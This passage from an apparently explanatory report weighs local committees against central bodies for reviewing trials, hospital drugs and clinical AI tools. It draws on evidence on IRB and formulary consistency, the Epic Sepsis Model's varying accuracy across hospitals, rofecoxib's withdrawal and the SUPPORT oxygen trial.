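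A third comparison avoided the last two problems. A research team submitted a trial involving premature babies to 12 English committees without telling them that it was comparing their answers, and replied to their queries as usual. Trace and Kolstoe applied the same score to the committees' minutes and got an average of 0.32. Nine committees eventually approved the trial and three refused. All three objected to opt-out consent, under which babies would join unless their parents declined, and two thought it wrong for any randomised trial.

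If the team had applied to only one of these committees at random, it would have had a one in four chance of refusal. Using a single IRB doesn't remove this luck, because the decision still depends on which board reviews the application.

Trace and Kolstoe note that earlier research found ethics committees relatively consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons. They cite, among other work, literature reviews by Edwards, Stone and Swift (2007) on differences between research ethics committees and by Abbott and Grady (2011) on 43 US studies. Agreement on final opinions is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because committees approve most protocols. If every committee approved 95% of protocols at random, two committees reviewing the same protocols would still agree on about 90% of them.

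Kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement between reviewers. It is 0 when they agree no more often than their overall approval rates would produce by luck, and 1 when they always agree. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006) calculated it for 18 applications, each of which went to three committees in the same English health region. All three committees agreed on 11 of the applications, and kappa was 0.286, which the researchers called slight agreement. With only 18 applications, the plausible range for kappa ran from just below 0 to 0.73, so agreement beyond chance could be almost absent or quite high. The researchers also picked the applications deliberately, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones.

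### Hospitals judging the same drug

Formulary committees should find it easier to agree than ethics boards, because they have the results of finished trials. Puigventós Latorre, Santos-Ramos and colleagues (2011), in *Variabilidad en la actividad y los resultados de la evaluación*, asked 513 Spanish hospitals about every drug their committees had considered in 2006. The 175 hospitals that replied held just over half the beds. For drugs that at least three hospitals had assessed, 19% of decisions went against the majority.

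The 81% figure makes the committees' agreement look somewhat stronger than it was. They accepted about 78% of the drugs on which they reached a decision, so someone who guessed "yes" every time would have been right nearly as often as someone who knew the majority view on each drug. The results for individual drugs are more informative. All 33 hospitals that considered cinacalcet, for a hormone disorder in kidney patients, accepted it. Of the 75 that considered eplerenone for heart failure after a heart attack, about three-quarters accepted it and most of the rest refused. Two hospitals picked at random from those that had decided on eplerenone would have given opposite answers 37% of the time. For the antibiotic cefditoren, the figure was about 50%.

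A refusal may matter less for a drug than for a trial, since the hospital often has a substitute. Only 30% of hospitals accepted the antidepressant escitalopram, but 44% classed it as equivalent to an alternative. But hospitals also disagreed about equivalence. Among assessments of drugs that some hospitals had declared equivalent to others, only 21% reached that conclusion.

Large and small hospitals accepted similar shares of drugs, and so did teaching and non-teaching hospitals and public and private ones. This is some evidence that local context is not the main reason committees decide differently, although a hospital's size is a crude measure of its needs. The differences seem to arise mostly before the vote. Committees had a written report for 77% of their decisions and followed its conclusion in 89% of those cases.

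Ortega Eslava, Puigventós Latorre and colleagues (2011), in *Caracterización y variabilidad de los informes de evaluación de medicamentos*, compared 416 drug evaluation reports from 28 hospitals. Spanish hospital pharmacists had set up a website to share the reports and a common template for writing them. The reports still conflicted on 25 (37%) of the 67 drugs that had enough clear recommendations to compare. Only 48 of the 416 reports cited one from another hospital.

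### Facts, values and chance

Two committees can disagree for three reasons. The facts at their sites may differ, as with antibiotic resistance. The committees may have different values, as the English committees did over opt-out consent. Or the disagreement may be due to chance, and the same committee might have decided differently on another day, perhaps because a different member was absent or the file came up at the end of a long meeting.

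When local committees disagree on the same case, only differences in the facts at each site clearly support the claim that each site needs its own decision on the merits. Differences in values might also support it if a committee really speaks for its community, but they often reflect only who happens to sit on it. Differences due to chance do not support it.

Ortega Eslava and colleagues looked for the reasons the Spanish reports conflicted on those 25 drugs. In four cases, about one in six, the reason was strictly local, because the hospitals treated different patients or had different patterns of antibiotic resistance. The researchers could not find a reason in seven cases. Most of the remaining 14 conflicts came from differences in criteria or policy, such as how strict a hospital was or how much it valued drugs that patients can take by mouth. These figures are rough because the researchers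 had to infer the reasons from the reports. They also cover only hospitals that chose to share their work, and those hospitals wrote their reports at different times between 2004 and 2007, when the evidence on a drug may have changed.

Comparing different committees can't show whether the seven unexplained cases were due to chance, however many committees take part. For example, six of 15 committees rejected the herbal medicine trial. Six committees may have firmly opposed such trials while nine firmly accepted them, or all 15 may have been alike, each with a 40% chance of rejecting the trial on any given day. In either case, we would expect about six rejections.

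To tell whether the committees disagree because of firm views or chance, the same committees must review the same file again. If their views are firm, none will change its decision. If each has a 40% chance of rejecting the trial at every review, 48% will change their decision on average, since the chance of rejecting once and accepting once, in either order, is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6.

Let p be the probability that a particular committee approves a file, and let m and V be the mean and variance of p across committees, so that V measures how much committees differ. Two different committees disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), while one committee reviewing the file twice disagrees with itself with probability 2m(1 − m) − 2V. The difference, 2V, is the part of the disagreement due to lasting differences between committees. Without a repeat review, only the first rate can be measured, and V could be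 anything from zero to its maximum, m(1 − m).

In the second review by Helfand and colleagues, each protocol went to a different board from the one that had approved it, so the results don't show how consistently a single board decides the same case. Testing the same board twice is also hard. Members who recognise a file will probably repeat their first answer for the sake of consistency, so the organisers would have to wait some months and change superficial details such as the sponsor's name. They couldn't wait too long, because new members or a new policy would make a difference in values look like chance.

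### Whether disagreement is a fault

Defenders of local review can reply that disagreement is sometimes useful because it allows comparisons that a single national decision would not. If some hospitals allow telephone consent and others don't, someone can compare how many relatives agree and how well they understand the trial. If some hospitals adopt a new drug and others wait, those that wait can learn from the early results, and fewer patients are exposed if the drug turns out badly.

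This is a good argument where the stakes of each decision are modest and somebody collects the results. But it supports planned variation, and accidental differences between committees are a poor substitute. Hospitals that adopt a drug early may have sicker patients or keener specialists, which makes the comparison unreliable. Hospitals may also ignore each other's results, as the Spanish pharmacists mostly did.

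Separate decisions also let a cautious hospital refuse a risky drug or trial without stopping the others. If a single IRB decided for every hospital, its refusal would stop the whole trial, which is better if the refusal was right and worse if it was a quirk of that board.

Committees can agree and still be wrong. In the ventilation trial, most of the IRBs were wrong on the simple question of whether a consent form was complete. Few of these studies have a right answer to compare the committees' decisions against. GAO found that neither OHRP nor FDA had assessed how well IRB reviews protect people, partly because no validated measures exist. So when 34 German and Austrian boards raise no objection to two studies, the studies may be sound, or all the boards may have missed the same thing.

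### The same test for an AI tool

A good test of how committees judge AI tools would need to measure both disagreement and error. For example, 30 hospitals with committees that approve AI tools could take part. The organisers would give each committee the same set of dossiers, one per tool, containing what a developer would normally supply, such as test results, the patients the tool was tested on and its proposed use. Each committee would then decide whether to adopt each tool, decline it or adopt it with conditions.

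Every committee would review each dossier three times. It would decide once for its own hospital and once for a fictional hospital, which would have the same stated number of beds, nurses and sepsis cases for every committee. Some months later, it would review the fictional case again with the surface details changed, to measure how much its decisions vary by chance. Disagreement between committees on the fictional hospital, beyond what chance produces, reflects their values and skill. If they disagree more when deciding for their own hospitals, the extra disagreement is a rough measure of how much local facts matter.

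Some of the dossiers should contain a planted flaw. For example, a developer might have counted a sepsis alert as a success even when doctors had already ordered antibiotics, making the tool seem to give early warnings when it was only following the doctors. Any committee that adopts the tool for early warning has made a mistake, whatever its values or patients. If 27 of 30 committees miss the flaw, they are highly consistent but wrong, and a central examiner who finds it would help all 27. If most committees find it, there is less reason to repeat the work centrally.

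Using more dossiers would make the estimate more precise but give each committee more work. Five dossiers would produce 150 repeat decisions. If committees reversed themselves in 20% of these, the true rate would probably lie between about 14% and 26%. However, each committee would have to complete 15 reviews, and the Spanish formulary committees assessed only about ten drugs each in a year. A pilot with two dossiers would require six reviews per committee, but the margin would widen to about ten percentage points either way.

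## What a site can see and what only a central body can see

Ortega Eslava and colleagues could trace only about one in six of the conflicts between Spanish drug reports to a strictly local cause. Local knowledge might still matter a great deal in those cases, because a committee that knows its own patients could catch a trial or drug that is wrong for them. Two groups of researchers looked at what ethics boards changed to see whether the boards used such knowledge. Others asked board members what a distant reviewer would miss.

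### What local boards changed

In the Parkinson's disease trial that Ravina and colleagues studied, most of the local boards' changes to the consent form inserted standard institutional wording. According to Check's summary, only 24% of the changes concerned the trial itself. That is a little over one change per hospital, and most of those seem to have dealt with recruitment expectations. Local knowledge should show most clearly in the consent form, because it tells patients what taking part will involve at their hospital.

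The reviews cost about $2,900 per board. In *Can multiple IRBs spoil the broth?*, an editorial on the study, Goldman (2010) argued that a central board could better judge the trial's risks and design a clear consent form. Local boards would check whether the researchers were qualified and whether they recruited patients without pressure. Goldman thought overloaded boards had too little time for these local questions, so giving up the duplicate review might leave them more time to use what they know.

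*The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study of substance abuse treatment in which researchers interviewed participants but did not assign them to treatments. The researchers' own university board approved the study, and then each of the eight participating medical centres required its own full review. The nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages, but the study's essential procedures did not change substantially. The extra reviews cost $56,191, or 16.8% of the grant. This figure is approximate because the researchers took the price of each board's work from a national database of typical costs.

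The boards mostly disagreed about the format of consent procedures and survey forms. Each expected to have the final say, so the same forms went through review many times. The boards would not communicate with one another, and the coordinating centre often could not contact their staff directly. If one board knew something useful about its patients, it had no direct way to tell the other eight.

The two studies show that local boards spend most of their visible effort on matters unrelated to local facts, but not that they lack local knowledge. Ravina and colleagues compared approved forms, so they could not detect a board that kept an unsuitable trial out of its hospital or advised a researcher informally without changing the documents. The substance abuse study carried so little risk that the absence of harm to participants is almost no evidence about the value of the reviews.

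### What a distant board would miss

Klitzman and colleagues interviewed people at single IRBs, who described four kinds of local knowledge. One was knowledge of culture and language. At one site, a large group of possible participants spoke only Navajo, and researchers might have been tempted to leave them out because translation is expensive. Another study required a high-fat diet that excluded fish, so that patients would absorb the drug. Many participants were Catholics who would not eat meat on Fridays, so they had trouble following the protocol.

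People also mentioned geography and income. An extra clinic visit may mean a subway ride in New York but a 90-minute drive in a rural area. Institutions differ too. A hospital's pharmacy may not have the drugs a trial needs, and a religious hospital may not allow a consent form to mention certain kinds of birth control.

The last kind of local knowledge was about the researchers. One director treated 20 ongoing studies under one researcher as a warning sign. A chair said that working locally meant knowing "the well-meaning but clueless" researchers as well as those who took shortcuts, and that a single IRB reviewing for many sites had none of this knowledge.

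The three questions on the SMART IRB form cover little of this, leaving out the researcher, the distance to the clinic and the pharmacy. A longer form could cover most of these things. Staff at single IRBs also look up sites online, and some institutions appoint a liaison to answer the board's questions. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) recommends standard ways of collecting local facts, based on the experience of a network that had supported more than 70 studies through over 800 reliance arrangements.

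Facts about researchers are harder to collect in this way. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Understanding IRB pSite Requirements* (2020) explains that each site completes a questionnaire on its investigators' qualifications and any local issues. The site's lead researcher and a representative of its ethics office must sign it. A researcher who cuts corners is unlikely to sign a form that includes that information. One chair told Klitzman and colleagues that warnings about such researchers came by telephone.

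Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024), in *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, asked a panel of experts how well current processes handle different local facts. Of the 20 who answered, 16 thought the processes dealt adequately with state and local laws, 14 with facts about institutions, 12 with facts about researchers and 9 with facts about participants. The panel rated the processes best on facts that anyone can look up. Panel members complained that nobody had settled which facts about participants mattered or who should review them. The academic experts came from some of the best-funded research centres, which may handle local facts better than most.

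Knowing the researchers can also make a board less independent. One staff member told Klitzman and colleagues that distance helped because people could not use personal influence. But *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* (Klitzman, 2011), based on interviews with leaders of 34 local IRBs, found that they valued informal conversations with researchers and felt a special duty to protect their own patients. These leaders were defending their own boards, but informal contact is the one source of knowledge that a questionnaire can't easily replace.

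### Where local facts change the answer

For most trials, local facts lead to adjustments such as a translated form or a smaller payment. For drugs and AI systems, local facts can determine whether the product is worth using.

Antibiotics are a good example. A hospital's laboratory tests bacteria from its patients and records how many each drug kills. Suppose 5% of the bacteria causing urinary infections resist a certain drug at one hospital and 30% at another. Doctors usually have to begin treatment before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, so if each hospital gives it to 200 patients, the drug will fail in about 10 at the first hospital and 60 at the second. The FDA can be right to approve the drug even though the second hospital should choose a different standard treatment. A central body could make that choice only if it had each hospital's current resistance figures.

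For an AI system that gives alerts, the equivalent local fact is how common the condition is. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the condition is.

Suppose two hospitals each use a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. At the first hospital, 2% of patients have the condition. The system flags 16 of those 20 patients and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, so 14% of its 114 alerts are right. At the second, 10% of patients have the condition. The system flags 80 of those 100 patients and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so 47% of its 170 alerts are right. Nurses have to check about seven alerts to find one real case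 at the first hospital and about two at the second.

In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of patients with the condition, the positive predictive value is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

Experience with the Epic Sepsis Model shows why a central body can't measure sensitivity and specificity once and leave each hospital to put its own value of *p* into this formula without testing the system itself. That would work only if sensitivity and specificity were the same everywhere.

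### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital sets the score at which staff receive an alert.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside test in 2021. According to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, they studied 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. By these figures, only about 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

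Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's answer that a hospital could reduce false alarms by choosing a higher alert threshold for doctors and nurses. But this would also have missed more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, and Epic had relied on billing codes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought its definition was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

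A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital system, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found a more basic problem. The model appeared accurate when researchers counted predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. By then, clinicians already suspected sepsis, so the alert was of little use. The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so its predictions could partly reflect decisions doctors had already made.

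This fault was in the model's design, so it could affect every hospital that used that version. An examiner with access to the inputs and a sample of time-stamped records could have checked for it once, before hundreds of hospitals bought the product. Instead, researchers at a large university hospital published their findings years after the product's release.

Epic has since changed the model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The second version uses a different kind of algorithm, and hospitals can adjust it with their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. At each system, they found the score at which the model caught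 60% of sepsis cases, then measured how often it was wrong.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | Alerts that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
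| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed cases that it caught at 14. The formula would also have misled a hospital that relied on another's results. Sepsis was more than twice as common among Michigan's patients as among MetroHealth's, so with the same sensitivity and specificity, Michigan's alerts should have been right more often. With MetroHealth's specificity, 39% of Michigan's alerts would have been right, but 13% were.

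Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model did better where patients tended to arrive with sepsis than where they developed it during a long and complicated stay. It also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get one. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition within that first hour and without a blood count, so the researchers excluded them. At Emory, the share was about 10%. A hospital could not learn from a national accuracy figure how many of its patients the model cannot help because the hospital's laboratory is too slow.

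Still, the redesign improved the model at all four systems. AUROC is the chance that a model will score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92. Each hospital can choose a better threshold, but only the developer can redesign the model for every customer.

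The four-system test has two limits. Every system had adjusted the model first, so nobody knows how the unadjusted version would have done. The researchers also measured accuracy, not whether fewer patients died. But the variation fits earlier results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version's accuracy varied by hospital in a comparison covering nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines outside tests of several Epic prediction tools and finds that they performed worse and less consistently than in Epic's own tests.

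Some choices in such a test should be the same everywhere. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compares the second version's predictions with three standard definitions of sepsis, using a silent run at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. With the same patients and predictions, the share of encounters with sepsis was 2.9% under one definition and 1.2% under another, and AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. If two hospitals use different definitions, they can't tell whether their results differ because of the patients or because of the definitions.

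How researchers count alerts matters just as much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies of such models count each patient once, although the model scores a patient many times during a stay. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 when each patient counted once and 0.72 when each prediction counted separately. The time allowed for a prediction to come true also matters. Of the Michigan predictions above the threshold, 13% were followed by sepsis at some point in the stay, but only 2% were followed by it within four hours. A developer could honestly advertise the better figure while a nurse saw performance closer to the worse one. A central body could require everyone to use the same definition, time limit and counting methods, while each hospital still tested the model on its own patients.

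### Faults too rare for one hospital to notice

Each hospital can measure how often common errors happen, but it may never see enough cases of a rare fault to recognize a pattern. Suppose an AI system makes a particular dangerous mistake once in every 5,000 uses, and a hospital uses it 1,000 times a year. In a given year, the hospital has about an 82% chance of seeing no cases and about a 16% chance of seeing exactly one, which staff could easily put down to bad luck or a tired doctor. The chance that they see two or more, and so have some reason to suspect the system, is about 2%.

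If 100 such hospitals use the system, they should expect 20 cases in total. About 16 hospitals will see one case, and only one or two will see more. A central body that received all 20 reports could notice a shared feature, such as the same unusual blood result.

This advantage depends on staff reporting the cases. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that voluntary systems miss more than 90% of serious drug side effects. If the 100 hospitals reported one case in ten, the central body should expect two reports instead of 20, with about a 40% chance of receiving fewer than two. AI faults may be even harder to recognise than side effects, because when a system fails to warn about a patient with sepsis, it can look as if the doctor missed the sepsis.

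The central body needs to know how often hospitals use the system as well as how many mistakes occur, because 20 mistakes in 100,000 uses are much less worrying than 20 in 10,000. This is one reason to collect usage figures automatically rather than rely only on people to send in reports.

Pooling can also hide a fault that affects one hospital. Suppose a laboratory sends its results to the AI system in the wrong unit, causing mistakes in 5% of one hospital's uses. The hospital would see about 50 mistakes in 1,000 uses, which would be hard to miss if it checked. Across 100 hospitals, the total would rise only from about 20 to 70 mistakes in 100,000 uses, which might look like a small general problem. A central body would need to break the results down by hospital to find the cause.

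### The case of rofecoxib

Many harmful effects are fairly common but look like ordinary illness. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in May 1999. It was a COX-2 inhibitor, a type of drug meant to cause less stomach bleeding than older painkillers such as ibuprofen. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because of excess heart attacks and strokes. By then more than 80 million patients had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2004).

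Some formularies did restrict the drug before then. According to its *National PBM Bulletin* (2004), the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) recommended from the start that doctors keep COX-2 inhibitors for patients at high risk of serious stomach complications. In 2001 it also advised caution in patients with a history of heart disease. The VA credited its regions and hospitals with following this guidance, which greatly reduced the number of patients who had to switch drugs when Merck withdrew rofecoxib.

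A group from the formulary committee at Parkland, a hospital system in Dallas, reviewed the COX-2 inhibitors about a year before the withdrawal. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Formulary Decision-makers update P&T policies following COX-2 inhibitors* (2005) reports that the group found them no better or safer than older painkillers, and the committee removed them from its list. Independent Health, an insurer in Buffalo, required patients to try older painkillers first.

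None of these bodies discovered the heart risk from its own patients. Parkland acted because the drugs cost more without a proven advantage, and the VA's 2001 warning drew on VIGOR, a large trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller. A single hospital would have struggled to see the risk. A later trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients with no history of heart disease. A hospital with 200 similar patients taking the drug for as long would expect about three extra cases, and staff would have had no obvious reason to link them to a painkiller.

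The committees protected some patients anyway, because they asked whether the new drug was better than those already in use. An AI committee could do the same. If a hospital refuses a system that shows no advantage over its current practice, its patients also avoid any faults not yet found in it.

This evidence is limited. People remember rofecoxib because it turned out badly. A committee that is equally strict with a good new drug delays a benefit to its patients, but few people write about those cases. The accounts from the VA and Parkland also come from the organisations themselves.

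Central restrictions did not always work, either. Australia's national medicines scheme advised doctors to prescribe COX-2 inhibitors only to certain patients, such as those with a history of stomach or bowel disorders. *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* reports that the number of users rose to about 250,000 in 2004, which suggests that doctors were not following the advice. A national guideline has no effect unless someone near the patient applies it, as a hospital pharmacist can by checking each order.

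Larger sets of records might have shown the problem sooner. Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched the records of British family doctors for rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. One method compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with their use in earlier three-month periods. It gave a signal within two years of the British launch. Another method compared patients who had an event with similar users who had not, and gave a signal after three years. Merck withdrew the drug more than five years after the launch.

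The two-year result probably makes early detection look easier than it would have been. The researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. Use of a new drug also grows over time, so a patient is more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, whether or not a heart attack follows. That could have inflated the first method's estimate, which was also very uncertain. But even the three-year result would have come well before the withdrawal, and no single family doctor could have produced it.

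A central body can also be slow to act on evidence it already has. After the VIGOR trial found more serious heart problems with rofecoxib, the FDA consulted its advisers in February 2001 but did not change the label until April 2002, according to Relias Media's *Rofecoxib withdrawal from market shakes the pharmaceutical industry*. *Failing the Public Health* argued that neither Merck nor the FDA had fulfilled its responsibilities to the public.

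Before any harm appears, hospitals can check whom the trials left out. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* sets out a way to do this for rofecoxib. It lists the illnesses and medicines that disqualified people from the trials, then looks for them among older arthritis patients in Western Australia who might have received the drug. A hospital considering an AI system could do the same with the patients the developer excluded from its tests. For Epic's model, these would include patients who develop sepsis within an hour of arriving, before they have had a blood count.

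### Changes after approval

AI systems are less stable than drugs. A tablet that a hospital buys in five years should contain the same drug as one it buys today, but an AI developer may replace the model, the hospital may adjust it, and its patients and staff may change.

Old versions can also stay in use long after a new one is released. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. So a report that "the Epic model" missed a patient is hard to interpret unless it gives the version, the alert threshold and the data the hospital used to adjust the model. A hospital may know these details, but only the developer or a central body can use them to warn every other hospital in the same position.

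Changes in patients can affect many hospitals at once. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how sepsis alerts rose when the pandemic began. A single hospital could not easily tell whether the cause was its patients, its data or the model. Finding the same rise at many hospitals made a purely local fault much less likely. Each hospital still had to decide how to respond, because its staffing determined how many alerts it could answer.

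Staff can also change how accurate a system appears. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture and the patient's organs were failing. An alert that prompts a doctor to place those orders is therefore more likely to count as correct. But if the alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the patient never meets the definition, and a useful alert counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues write that this problem has no standard solution, although sepsis rates at their four health systems stayed close to earlier levels.

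A hospital can measure a model most cleanly before staff see its alerts. Dutta and colleagues found no change in accuracy over about six months, but they ran the model silently, so doctors could not react to it. Once alerts are live, a hospital has no unaffected group of its own patients for comparison. A central body could compare hospitals that have switched to a new version with similar hospitals that have not. Some organisations were still using Epic's first version, so this comparison would have been possible if someone had collected the same data from both groups.

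Much of the pooling of AI incident reports is still voluntary. The public AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems, and its entry on Epic's sepsis model includes the Becker's article. A hospital can learn from press reports like this that others have had trouble, but not how many patients the fault affected or how often hospitals used the system. Some laws now require organisations to report serious incidents, but this can help only if somebody first recognises the incident.

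In the 2026 study, researchers compared results from four health systems without moving any patient data between sites. The health systems agreed on a definition of sepsis, a target of catching 60% of cases, and a method of analysis, and each then analysed its own data. A central body could ask many more hospitals to do this every year. Smaller hospitals would need help, because the method requires staff who can extract the records and run the analysis.

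## Whether local committees have enough expertise and time

The four health systems that jointly tested Epic's sepsis model had analysts to do the work. Most ethics boards and hospital committees depend on people who do reviews alongside another job. A committee's local knowledge does little for patients if no member has the time or training to apply it.

### Volunteers and paid reviewers

Universities run 56% of the American ethics boards (IRBs) that GAO counted. Boards at universities and hospitals are made up largely of faculty, doctors and other employees who are not paid for the work. Experts told GAO that other duties limit the time these members can give to protocols. Independent IRBs often meet weekly or several times a week, and they can pay their members and hire staff to prepare the files.

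Independent IRBs are usually faster. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at other institutions reported about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few to represent the more than 2,000 IRBs, but a RAND study of 263 boards, which GAO cites, found that university boards took 44 days on average when the full board had to meet. University boards are slower only partly because they lack time. They sometimes try to improve a study's design as well as check its safety, and universities may send protocols to a scientific committee too.

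A board that reviews quickly can still judge badly. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that it had secretly tested three independent institutional review boards with a protocol for a fictitious medical device, and one approved it.

Local boards also use some of their limited time to monitor ongoing studies. Four of the five university, hospital and other affiliated boards that GAO interviewed said they or their institutions made routine visits to studies, compared with two of the six independent IRBs. But none of those four boards made routine visits to other institutions' studies when acting as their single IRB. Two of them expected each institution's own compliance staff to do that work, so a hospital that hands over ethical review still needs people who can check on researchers.

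The staff who prepare files matter as well as the members who vote. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 trials at five University of California campuses. Approval took longer where each staff member handled more protocols, and less time where a larger share of staff held a professional certificate in ethics review. Three of the 15 committees handled 30% of the late-stage multi-site trials but accounted for 82% of the unusually slow committee reviews. Their median review took 57 days, compared with 28.5 days at the other 12. All the campuses follow the same university policies, so the rules alone don't explain the gap. The study measured only speed, and the slower committees may have been more careful.

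### How experienced chairs rated the same risks

Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004) tested judgment more directly in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*. They telephoned the chairs of 188 American IRBs that reviewed research on children and asked them to rate the risk of several procedures in healthy 11-year-olds.

Under federal rules, the ratings affect which studies a board may approve. If a study offers the children in it no direct benefit, the board may approve it only when the risk is minimal (no greater than in daily life or routine tests) or a minor increase over minimal.

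| Procedure in a healthy 11-year-old | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal | More than a minor increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Magnetic resonance scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography, a test of muscles and nerves | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| One dose of an antibiotic with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

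The remaining chairs did not know. Among those who gave a rating for the antibiotic, two picked at random would have disagreed nearly half the time on whether a board could approve the study.

Some of the ratings also conflict with the federal definition. An allergy skin test is a routine test, yet 70% of chairs rated it above minimal risk. A child's car trip across town in rush hour carries about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the same as the antibiotic. Chairs can reasonably differ over how much risk a child should bear for research, but the rule requires them to compare that risk with the risks of daily life, and they seem not to have known how large those are.

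About 80% of the respondents had served on an IRB for at least six years, and 91% said they were moderately or very familiar with the federal rules for research on children. They answered alone, by telephone, so a full committee with the protocol in front of it might have done better. Shah and colleagues concluded that boards needed clearer guidance and data on the risks of research procedures. Local committees would not need to collect these data, because a procedure such as a skin test is about as risky for a healthy child in one state as in another.

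### The SUPPORT trial

SUPPORT, an NIH-funded trial of oxygen treatment for extremely premature babies, started the best-known recent dispute about whether boards had missed a risk. Too much oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes and cause blindness, while too little may damage the brain or kill. At the time, doctors generally tried to keep oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, between 85% and 95%. SUPPORT randomly assigned about 1,300 babies to a target of either 85–89% or 91–95%. At least 23 IRBs reviewed the trial for about 22 sites.

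In the results, published in 2010, severe eye disease affected 8.6% of the surviving babies in the low-oxygen group and 17.9% in the high-oxygen group. However, 19.9% of the low-oxygen group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% of the high-oxygen group. The researchers estimated one additional death for about every two cases of severe eye disease prevented.

In March 2013, HHS's OHRP told the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site for this part of the trial, that its consent form had broken the rules. The form said that lower oxygen might help prevent blindness, but the only possible risk it listed from this part of the study was damage to the skin under the oxygen sensor. OHRP found similar problems in all the forms that 23 IRBs had approved. None listed death as a risk and only two listed blindness, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for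 Human Research Protections' Evaluation of the Surfactant, Positive Pressure* (2014).

Many of the consent forms followed a template that told parents there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby" because every treatment in the study was standard care. OHRP rejected this reasoning because a doctor outside the trial could aim for the middle of the usual range of oxygen levels, while the trial pushed each baby towards one end. One hospital's consent form gave the usual range there as 88–94%. By OHRP's estimate, a baby who joined the trial there had more than a one in four chance of receiving oxygen levels of 85–88%, which the hospital would otherwise have tried to avoid.

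Prominent researchers defended the boards. *Informed consent, standard of care debated at OHRP meeting* (2013) reports that 46 leaders in bioethics and paediatrics urged OHRP to withdraw its finding. The trial's investigators, the heads of its funding agencies and the editor of the journal that published it also defended the consent process. They argued that both targets lay within usual care, so nobody could have foreseen an added risk. The University of Alabama replied to OHRP that no trial had shown a difference in risk between the two ranges. One commentator went further and criticised the boards for requiring parental consent at all.

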